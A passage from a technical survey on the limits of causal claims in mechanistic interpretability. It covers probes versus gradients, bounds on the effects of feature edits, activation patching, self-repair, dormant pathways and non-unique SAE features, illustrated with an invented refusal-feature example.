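The Stein residual arises when the readout is curved. For example, the line through the points on x³ at x = −1 and x = 1 has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points, so the residual is 1 − 3 = −2.

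The omitted-variable term is another form of the confounding described in the earlier sections. The probe predicts the output perfectly from the first entry because the second entry always accompanies it. The edit changes only the first entry, which the readout does not use, so the output stays the same.

The covariance matters for ablations, which change the activation most where the feature is strongest. In the example, the readout is also most sensitive there, and the probe doesn't capture this because it multiplies the average edit by a single slope. The covariance is zero for a steering edit that adds the same vector to every prompt.

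In the ablation example, the probe nevertheless predicts the full effect exactly, while the first-order effect is twice as large as the full effect. This is because the slope is 1 at the activation 2 but falls to zero as the edit moves the activation to 0. The decomposition therefore explains why a probe differs from the gradient, but experiments are needed to test whether the gradient predicts the effect of the full edit.

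### Gradients and probes on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The output was the log probability of the correct answer. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755, which they grouped by task, answer and prompt length.

No evaluation group had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while a single token's activation has between 768 and 4,096 entries. In the median case, about 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside V, mostly because the groups were so small. For refusal, the readout is the same for every prompt, so all prompts can go in one group. Even 1,000 prompts, however, would leave at least 3,097 of the 4,096 dimensions of one Llama token unobserved, and a random edit would have about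 87% of its length outside V. With many thousands of prompts, V could fill the whole space. The proposition would then no longer apply, although the readout could still be nonlinear between the recorded activations.

The probes' coefficients greatly overstated the effects of edits. For features selected by a feature-importance method, the first-order effect was typically 3–5% of the probe's coefficient. For features selected for their large coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering edit. The gradient predicted the sign of that measured effect in all 380 cases, and its size almost exactly.

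Small groups make the coefficients noisy, so the team simulated what noise alone would produce. The typical ratio would have been 7–23%, compared with the observed 3–5%, so noise doesn't explain the gap in size. Noise could explain why the probe and the gradient often disagreed about the sign for the features from the importance method. They disagreed in 22–36% of cases, and noise alone would have produced disagreement in 39–45%.

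For ablations of single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the full effect in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, against 17–35% for the probe. The probe fell below the 50% expected by chance because it used only the last token of the prompt, where many features are never active. For those features it predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. Averaging over all the tokens of the prompt almost eliminated predictions of no change, but the sign still disagreed with the first-order effect in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average.

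This affects which features to choose. For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the importance method ranked first raised this to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was only a quarter as long. The team picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

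The gradient also has limits. The small steering edits changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. When the team added as much of a feature's direction as the feature's highest recorded strength, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in at least 93% of cases. At five times that amount, its predictions were off by more than half for 39–74% of features, depending on the model and how the team selected the features.

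### Which assumptions give a finite range?

Guo and colleagues derive no finite range, so the ranges in this part are an extrapolation from their proof.

The simplest assumption is that the output is bounded. After any edit, the refusal rate on the 1,000 invented prompts lies between 0 and 1. The unedited rate is 0.41, so the full effect lies in [−0.41, 0.59]. This range depends only on the baseline rate, so the recorded activations don't narrow it. The earlier bounds on the effect of making T active everywhere were narrower, from −0.14 to 0.56, because T was already active on 300 prompts and their outcomes were known. An edit that adds a fixed vector to every activation changes the activations on those prompts too, so their known outcomes no longer narrow the range.

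Limits on the output do not restrict the first-order effect. The rival readout G is impossible for a probability, since a linear term eventually takes it above 1, but a ripple can replace the linear term:

G(x) = F(x) + F(x)(1 − F(x)) · sin(ζ · (x − x₁)).

This function stays between 0 and 1 and equals F at every recorded activation. Its gradient at those activations differs from F's by F(1 − F)ζ, which can be as large as we like unless every recorded probability is exactly 0 or 1.

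A limit L on the gradient's length (a Lipschitz bound) does help. The part of a fixed edit outside V, e⊥, then contributes between −L‖e⊥‖ and L‖e⊥‖ to the first-order effect. In the two-prompt example, the edit (1, 0.3) has an unseen part of length 0.3. If the readout is also linear along the seen direction, the effect lies in 0.2 ± 0.3L. With L = 0.6, this is [0.02, 0.38], so the effect is positive. With L = 1, it is [−0.1, 0.5], so the sign remains uncertain.

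The part of an edit inside V can contribute at most L times its own length, so this range can exclude zero only if that part is longer than the part outside V. In the groups that Guo and colleagues used, the outside part was typically 30 to 40 times as long as the inside part, so the range could not have determined the sign for any value of L.

If the cap holds everywhere, and not just at the recorded activations, it also limits the full effect. An edit can change each prompt's refusal probability by at most L times the edit's length, and the probability must stay between 0 and 1. Treating the rates in the invented table as each prompt's probability gives these ranges:

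| L × length of the edit | Range for the change in the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | [−0.10, 0.08] |
| 0.5 | [−0.27, 0.36] |
| 1 or more | [−0.41, 0.59] |

All of these ranges contain zero, but recorded activations near the edited one can narrow a range enough to exclude it. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), which deals with choosing treatments for cases unlike those on record, generalises Manski's bounds by limiting an unseen outcome using the nearest recorded outcomes and an assumed cap on the slope. Suppose an edit moves a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.13 to within a distance of 1 of a recorded activation with probability 1.00. If the slope cap L is 0.3, the new probability is at least 0.70, so the edit raised it by at least 0.57. A slope cap is most informative about edits that end near recorded activations.

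Methods that learn bounds by training neural networks need a similar cap on slope. In *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024) search for the smallest and largest effects among neural causal models that fit the data. They prove that without a slope cap, a model can match the observed distribution arbitrarily closely and still give an effect very different from the true one, even when perfect data would determine the effect. With the cap and enough data, the estimated lower bound does not exceed the true effect and is not much looser than the best possible bound.

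### How steep are real networks?

Only the simplest language models seem able to perform well with a small guaranteed bound on their slope. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of transformer language models within set limits throughout training. A small model trained on Shakespeare's text did well with a bound below 2. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. When they relaxed the weight limits enough for the model to match the baseline, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

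That number covers the whole network. If every layer contributed equally, the bound from the middle layer to the output would be about 10¹³². It would narrow the ranges in the table only for edits shorter than about 10⁻¹³², which is far below the smallest positive number such networks can represent.

Ordinary transformers lack even this guarantee. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that standard attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no slope cap that holds for all inputs. A cap exists if input size is limited, but *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the cap grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would make it ten times as large. To get a cap, Newhouse and colleagues had to change the attention operation and remove the layers that rescale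 activations.

The true maximum slope is probably far below these bounds. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any activation of the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case. The usual way to get an upper bound is to multiply the maximum slopes of all the layers, which *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as simple but very loose. The alternative is to measure the slope at a sample of inputs and take the largest value. This shows only that the maximum is at least that large, so a researcher who uses it as an upper bound is assuming that no other input has a steeper slope.

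That assumption is doubtful for large edits. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations sit in separate regions, or basins. Its hypothesis is that later layers pull a slightly disturbed activation back into its basin, and that steering works by pushing the activation into another one. The readout would then be flat around natural activations and steep at the boundaries. Take an invented readout with one dimension,

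F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 1))).

At x = 0, its slope is about 0.0005, so the gradient predicts that adding 2 will raise the refusal probability by 0.001. The probability actually rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The slope reaches 2.5 at x = 1, but activations recorded only near 0 and 2 would not show this.

### Edits that leave the natural activations

Several common interventions take activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. One added the difference between two average activations, another replaced activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and the third swapped a learned part of the activation between two prompts. In each case, the difference between edited and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural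 activations.

Exchanging coordinates between two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

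The divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. It can mislead when it activates a "hidden pathway", their term for a part of the network that natural inputs of that kind never use. They build a small network with three hidden units, each outputting zero unless its input is positive. A positive total means class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
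| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit adds the difference between the A and B averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It changes the class of both B activations to A, but the first changes only through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations.

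The example also shows that the problem isn't limited to the cases covered by Guo and colleagues' proposition. A difference between averages is a combination of differences between recorded activations, so this edit lies inside V. Yet a network without unit 3 would give the same output on all four natural activations but still assign the first B activation to class B after the edit, so the record doesn't determine what the edit does.

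A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed in testing. When Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context variable, the edited activation produced class A when that variable was below 0.75, but produced a third class when it was higher. Someone who tested only low values would conclude that the edit worked as intended.

Larger edits carry more of this risk. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a model of steering that assumes, without deriving it, that capability declines as activations move away from natural ones. Experiments that compare straight and curved paths give more direct evidence. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), models answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Adding a fixed direction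 led to outputs unlike any the model normally gives, while following a curved surface fitted to natural activations kept the outputs much closer to normal. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same contrast when steering a model's predictions of numbers drawn from a bell curve.

Researchers can also train an intervention to stay close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between each edited activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when divergence is smaller.

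An edit that stays close to natural activations has a clear advantage for bounds because there are recorded outcomes near where it ends. But such an edit often can't isolate one feature. When overlap is lacking, the rest of the activation nearly determines T, so changing T alone creates a combination that natural inputs rarely produce. Keeping the activation natural means changing the rest of it too. The earlier edit that copied a whole activation from another prompt did this, and its effect was 0.70 instead of 0.29.

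## Are bounds still needed when the intervention can be run?

A researcher who has a network's weights can run each of the 1,000 invented prompts again with the edit and observe the missing outcomes instead of inferring them. This replaces the range [−0.17, 0.83] with a single number for that edit.

For small edits, the researcher may not need a second run. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of the readout, which recorded activations can't provide. The first-order effect of any edit can then be calculated from that gradient.

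Running an intervention removes the need for bounds on a fully specified edit and outcome, but only for the prompts that were run. A claim about what a feature or circuit does usually goes beyond those runs, so it may still need bounds.

### Sampling error in patching experiments

The standard experiment of this kind is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt, and records how the behaviour changes. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the usual test, the model supplies the last word of a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The outcome is the logit of the right name, Mary, minus the logit of the wrong one, John.

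*Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats such an evaluation as a survey. The researcher first declares a population of prompts and a population of interventions, and the target is the average score over both. For patching, the score is the share of the normal behaviour that returns when some heads' outputs from a clean run are copied into a run on a corrupted prompt:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), cut off at 0 and 1.

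An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the sample size in advance. If the researcher instead keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true average more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval for every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. In the simplest version, the half-width after 2,000 samples is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval with a fixed sample size.

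A second version gives much tighter bounds when the scores vary little. For each candidate value of the average, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. A gambler facing fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the half-width after 2,000 samples to about 0.005. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96–97% of the behaviour on average. For the 13-head circuit, this version needed 102 samples to establish a recovery of at least 90% and 357 to establish at least 95%. The simplest version needed 1,875 samples to establish 90% and could not establish 95% with 2,000.

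A researcher who tests all 144 heads and reports only the largest effect also has to correct for having picked the largest. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the heads makes the simple fixed-size interval about 1.5 times as wide.

Unlike an identified set, these intervals shrink as the sample grows. Suppose a team runs an edit on randomly chosen requests and records the change in refusal for each as −1, 0 or 1. The simple interval for a fixed sample size gives the average effect a half-width of 0.14 with 400 requests and 0.014 with 40,000. The no-assumption range from ordinary runs has a width of 1 in both cases.

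More samples can't show which population of interventions is the right one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also tested reduced versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. One kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. The test swapped some of the kept units' activations between two images and checked whether the full and reduced networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound estimates, but of different quantities. The paper says it addresses estimation, not whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

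### Combinations that nobody has run

Suppose that patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5. To explain a whole circuit, we would like to reuse that number after an upstream head, A, has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally isn't enough to determine whether this is justified.

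They summarise the heads' outputs by two numbers, a and b, with ordinary values a₀ and b₀. If B's output depends on A's through an affine function, patching A makes B recompute to b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at a₀. The experiments therefore reach only two lines in the plane of possible values, and the term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. Adding any multiple of it to a hypothesis about the readout leaves every prediction for single patches unchanged. Kadu and colleagues call the set of all such undetectable differences the blind space.

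Suppose the ordinary values of A and B are both 0, and B is recomputed as half of A's value. The two readouts below agree whenever a researcher patches one head and lets the rest of the network run.

| Intervention | a | b | Readout a + b | Readout a + b − 2a(b − a/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
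| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Once A has changed, patching B raises the first readout by 1 and lowers the second by 1. With a coefficient of λ instead of −2, the effect on the second readout would be 1 + λ, so without further assumptions the single patches are compatible with any effect. The same construction shows that a record of ordinary activations is not enough to bound the effect, but here the record consists of interventions.

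The blind space grows with the number of heads. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 16 determined combinations, so 71.4% is undetermined. By the same formula, the share would be about 98% for a circuit of 26 heads, the size of the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task. These percentages describe possible interactions, not the probability that an explanation is wrong, since a network may have few or none of those interactions.

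They also assume affine connections. If the connection between the heads is a normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, only polynomials of degree five or more can go undetected. If it is a softmax, the function attention uses to weight tokens, no polynomial can. These results also assume idealised connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches always gave some evidence of every cubic interaction, but it was often weak. In 171 runs, patching both sites made the interaction predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

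Whether such an interaction exists is a separate question, which someone with the weights can answer by running the missing combinations. Write Y(u, v) for the readout when A's output is set to u and B's to v, with 0 meaning that a head keeps its ordinary output. The change in B's effect is then

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

In the table this is 0 for the first readout and −2 for the second.

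Kadu and colleagues measured how much changing an S-Inhibition head in GPT-2 small shifts the effect of a Name Mover head. Name Movers write the correct name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads turn the Name Movers' attention away from the name that occurs twice. In the median run, the shift was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect. The largest shift within a run was typically 17.4%. When the team repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, the results met the preregistered size limits in all eight sentence templates.

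This favours reusing effects measured one head at a time. The team still calls the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads failed, as most of those heads' interactions were too small to separate from rounding error. That comparison would have shown whether the published pairs interact more than other pairs, so its failure doesn't undermine the finding that the published pairs' interaction is small.

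Fitting a flexible model to the single patches was a poor substitute for running the combinations. A cubic model's predictions of the interaction were off by 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction. The model's nominal 95% limits contained every measured interaction in only 12 of 31 runs.

The 2.62% figure applies narrowly, however, because the experimenters forced the Name Mover's output to a chosen value. S-Inhibition heads work by changing what Name Movers attend to, and therefore what they write, so forcing the output blocks that route. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) let later heads recompute and found much larger interactions on the same task. After they ablated one S-Inhibition head, the effects of two heads that push towards the wrong name fell by half.

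The measured effect also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying one Name Mover's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, while copying its corrupted output into the clean run lowers it by only 0.29. The gap is an interaction between that head and the rest of the model, which is in a different state in the two experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and the greatest curvature of the readout in between. The gap is therefore small when the two prompts are nearly identical. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, patching in either direction gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 small's heads (a correlation of 0.996). For one version of the Mary-and-John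 task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

Groups of heads interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it, favouring the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

### Compensation after an ablation

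A component can contribute a lot even if ablating it has little effect, because other components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text and found it in many later layers of different models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

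Suppose component A adds 3 to a refusal score, and a later component B subtracts a third of A's output. Together they add 2, so deleting A lowers the score by 2. This correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but A's direct contribution is 3. B follows the same rule before and after the deletion, though the rise in its output from −1 to 0 may look like a reaction to losing A. To measure A's direct contribution, a researcher has to delete A while holding B's output at −1.

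Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally changes gradually with the size of the intervention. They had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. Of these contributions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to how far the neurons were moved, 52 of them in opposition to the main neurons. A backup that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of the response range. The study covers one task at one token position, and they chose directions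 linked to words for truth and falsity, so other cases of self-repair may work differently.

The usual ways of deleting a component also remove different amounts of its signal. For example, a neuron might have the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement moves it past the value that means "false". Setting it to 0 on the false statement moves it further from "true", which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, would remove the difference in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues found that none of the standard methods let the experimenter control how much of the signal is removed. The amount varies from one pair of statements to the next, so two ablation studies of the same neuron can disagree even if neither made a measurement error.

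### Patches that act through dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction of an activation instead of a whole component, hoping to isolate one variable. Such a patch can succeed by activating a hidden pathway of the kind that Grant and colleagues described. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows with a network of three hidden neurons how this can mislead. For example, let the neurons and the output be

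h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through h₃. The first neuron carries x but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so its pathway is dormant.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run on x = 5, the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. Patching h₃, the neuron the network actually uses, gives the same output. Someone who saw only that the first patch worked might conclude that the network stores x in the direction (1, 1, 0).

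The paper recommends removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output, then patching again. In this example, only h₂ remains. It is 0 on both inputs, so the second patch changes nothing, which exposes the illusion.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the same problem in GPT-2 small. Patching one misleading direction in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output changed it by only 8%. An effect larger than the whole component's suggests that a direction is misleading but doesn't prove it, because a direction that the 2023 paper considers valid also had a larger effect. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help either, because the patch changes the activation by one part of the difference between two natural activations, so the change is never larger than that difference.

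Other researchers have replied that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. They are meaningful when the claim is about what the patch does to the model. A claim about how the model handles ordinary prompts needs evidence that those prompts use the same pathway, which repeating the patch doesn't provide.

### Certifying a whole range of inputs or patches

A researcher can run any one edit but not every edit in a continuous range. Formal verification deals with such ranges by computing limits on a network's output that provably hold for all inputs in a set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to find circuits that match the full network throughout a region. Their condition is

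|full network(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the test images,

where each term is the logit of the correct class. They connect a copy of the circuit to the same input as the full network and ask a verification program to bound the difference between the two outputs. Starting from the full network, they remove components one at a time and keep each removal only if the program can still certify the condition.

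For comparison, they also chose circuits in the usual way, by checking the condition only at the test images.

| Task | Components in the network | Usual circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, usual | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
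| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the usual circuits failed on some inputs close to images on which they had passed, and the certified circuits needed only a few more components. In a wider region, a certified circuit can keep so much of the network that it explains little. When Hadad and colleagues widened the region for the digits by making ε five times as large, none of the usual circuits held throughout it, and the certified circuits kept on average 29 of the 31 neurons.

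The same method can test a circuit against a range of patches, where the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region would produce, instead of being fixed at zero or at their averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits chosen with fixed values passed this test, depending on the task and the value used.

Such a certificate is itself a bound. It covers the worst case for a small network, not just the worst sampled case, and the earlier range over permitted edits would require the same for a large network. If the check succeeds, the condition holds everywhere in the region. The answer is unknown if the program runs out of time, which happened in 1–5% of the main robustness checks.

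The digit network has 10,479 parameters, several hundred thousand times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that verified circuits and interpretability-based proofs are still confined to small models. Attention is one obstacle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that verifiers that always reach an answer scale poorly to it, so the paper certifies attention mechanisms only in a neighbourhood of a given input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program throughout a declared domain, and modifies models to make such claims easier to check. It does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models as a whole.

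### Readers who cannot run the edit

Joshi and colleagues compare interpretability to examining two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A person can't tell them apart by looking or weighing, but can with a magnet. Similarly, what a person can learn about a network depends on what they can do to it, and many people who rely on claims about a model can't edit its activations.

Customers of a commercial model often see only its outputs. In the prompt example, they would know that the model refuses 41% of requests, but they wouldn't know on which requests T is active. The effect of T could then be anything from −1 to 1, which is the full possible range. It would be 1 if the model refused exactly when T was active, and −1 if the model refused exactly when T was inactive.

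The reader of a published report has more information but can't add experiments. If the report gives only the effects of single patches on a logit difference, those results may not limit the effect of two patches together to any finite range, as in the two-head example. Authors can prevent this by also publishing the combined runs.

New inputs are a problem even for the owner of the weights, who can't test prompts that nobody has written yet. A confidence interval covers future prompts only if they come from the population that the researcher sampled. For other prompts, one can extend Manski's worst-case reasoning as follows, though this step is an extrapolation. Suppose an edit raised refusals on the 1,000 invented prompts by 0.24, from 0.41 to 0.65, and that 20% of future prompts will be jailbreaks of a kind that nobody has tested. If the other 80% resemble the tested prompts, the average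 effect of the edit lies between

0.8 × 0.24 − 0.2 ≈ −0.01 and 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 ≈ 0.39.

The sign of the average effect is certain only if the untested kind makes up less than about 19% of all jailbreaks. Running the unedited model on the new jailbreaks can narrow the range. If it refuses 30% of them, the edit can lower that rate by at most 0.30 and raise it by at most 0.70. The range for the average effect then narrows to [0.13, 0.33], so the edit must raise refusals overall, even though nobody has run it on any of the new jailbreaks.

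## How far does the answer depend on which features were chosen?

Every range so far assumes a particular feature bottleneck, which someone chose by training an SAE of a certain size from a certain random seed and picking a feature from it. Another team could study the same network, end up with a different T and W, and calculate a different range.

### A range for analysts who can't choose

Suppose three teams train SAEs on the same model, and each finds a feature that it labels "harmful request". The model refuses the same 410 of the 1,000 invented prompts for all three teams, but each team's feature is active on a different set of prompts.

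| | Refusals, feature active | Refusals, feature inactive | Raw difference | No-assumption range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 (the original) | 270 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 0.70 | [−0.17, 0.83] |
| SAE 2 | 190 of 200 | 220 of 800 | 0.68 | [−0.23, 0.77] |
| SAE 3 | 330 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 0.50 | [−0.25, 0.75] |

An analyst with no reason to prefer one SAE over the others has to report every value that at least one of them allows, which is the union of the three ranges, [−0.25, 0.83]. Researchers who use partial identification treat any unresolved assumption this way, but nobody seems to have applied the method to the choice of features, so using it here is an extrapolation.

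Without assumptions, the choice of SAE matters little. Each range runs from a − 1 to a, where a is the share of prompts on which the feature and refusal agree. The union of the ranges is therefore 1.08 wide, which is 1 plus the difference between the largest and smallest a. The choice matters more when the other assumptions are strong. If all three teams assume no confounding, each reports a single number. These numbers run from 0.50 to 0.70, and all of that remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of SAE.

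The choice of W can matter even more. A team that includes the weapon variable in W adjusts for it and reports 0.29, while a team that leaves it out reports 0.70. Both assume they left out no confounders. An analyst who can't tell which team is right has to report both numbers, because their average, about 0.50, would be wrong in either case.

The union also depends on which features are allowed. If any yes-or-no function of the activation counts as a feature, we can choose one active exactly when the model is likely to refuse, and another active exactly when it is likely to comply. For a model that is nearly always certain to do one or the other, the union is then close to [−1, 1], which is what we would know without any data. An analyst therefore needs a rule for excluding features, and that rule is an assumption.

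### Explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the field's own tests leave only one admissible explanation. They used networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network combines and which neurons compute them.

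They first listed every circuit that computes XOR by itself, and every consistent way of reading its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 readings each. They then took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that match the intermediate gates. They tested each match by interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the output is what the algorithm predicts when the neurons' values from a run on one input are copied into a run on another. Both algorithms reached 100%, and 159 ways of assigning their gates to neurons were perfect.

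Increasing the layer size from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so these counts may not carry over to them. Still, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

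The number also depends on how freely an analyst may define features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from activations to features can be any invertible function, a network matches every algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all information about the input and can produce every output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the network's input and substitute an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. In that case the map itself carries out the algorithm, so the match gives no information about the network.

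Their experiments show that such maps can be learned. Language models with random weights can't do the Mary-and-John task, but the maps still reached 100% interchange accuracy on them. Linear maps, which essentially rotate the activation, came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. Restricting the maps to linear ones is therefore an identifying assumption, like monotone response. Sutter and colleagues find this assumption intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally, and they cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

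### Features that change with size and seed

SAEs assume that features are linear directions, but this assumption does not make their features unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer. Many of these features improved the reconstruction because they supplied information the smaller SAE had missed, while many others made it worse because they duplicated information already there. According to Lin and Liu (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, about a third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one.

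A larger SAE may combine features as well as add missing ones. To describe objects with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, with two active for each object. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active for each object. Training favours having few active features, so it favours the nine. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs, and a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and suggest trying several sizes for each task.

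The size of the SAE affects the bounds on ablation. In the prompt example, removing T can lower the refusal rate by at most 0.27. Suppose a larger SAE splits T into a weapons feature, active on 200 of the 300 prompts, and a drugs feature, active on the other 100. If the model refuses 180 of the weapons prompts and 90 of the drugs prompts, removing the weapons feature alone can lower the rate by at most 0.18, and removing the drugs feature alone by at most 0.09. A researcher using the smaller SAE could truthfully report that a single feature may account for 27 percentage points of refusal, and one using the larger SAE that neither danger feature accounts for more than 18.

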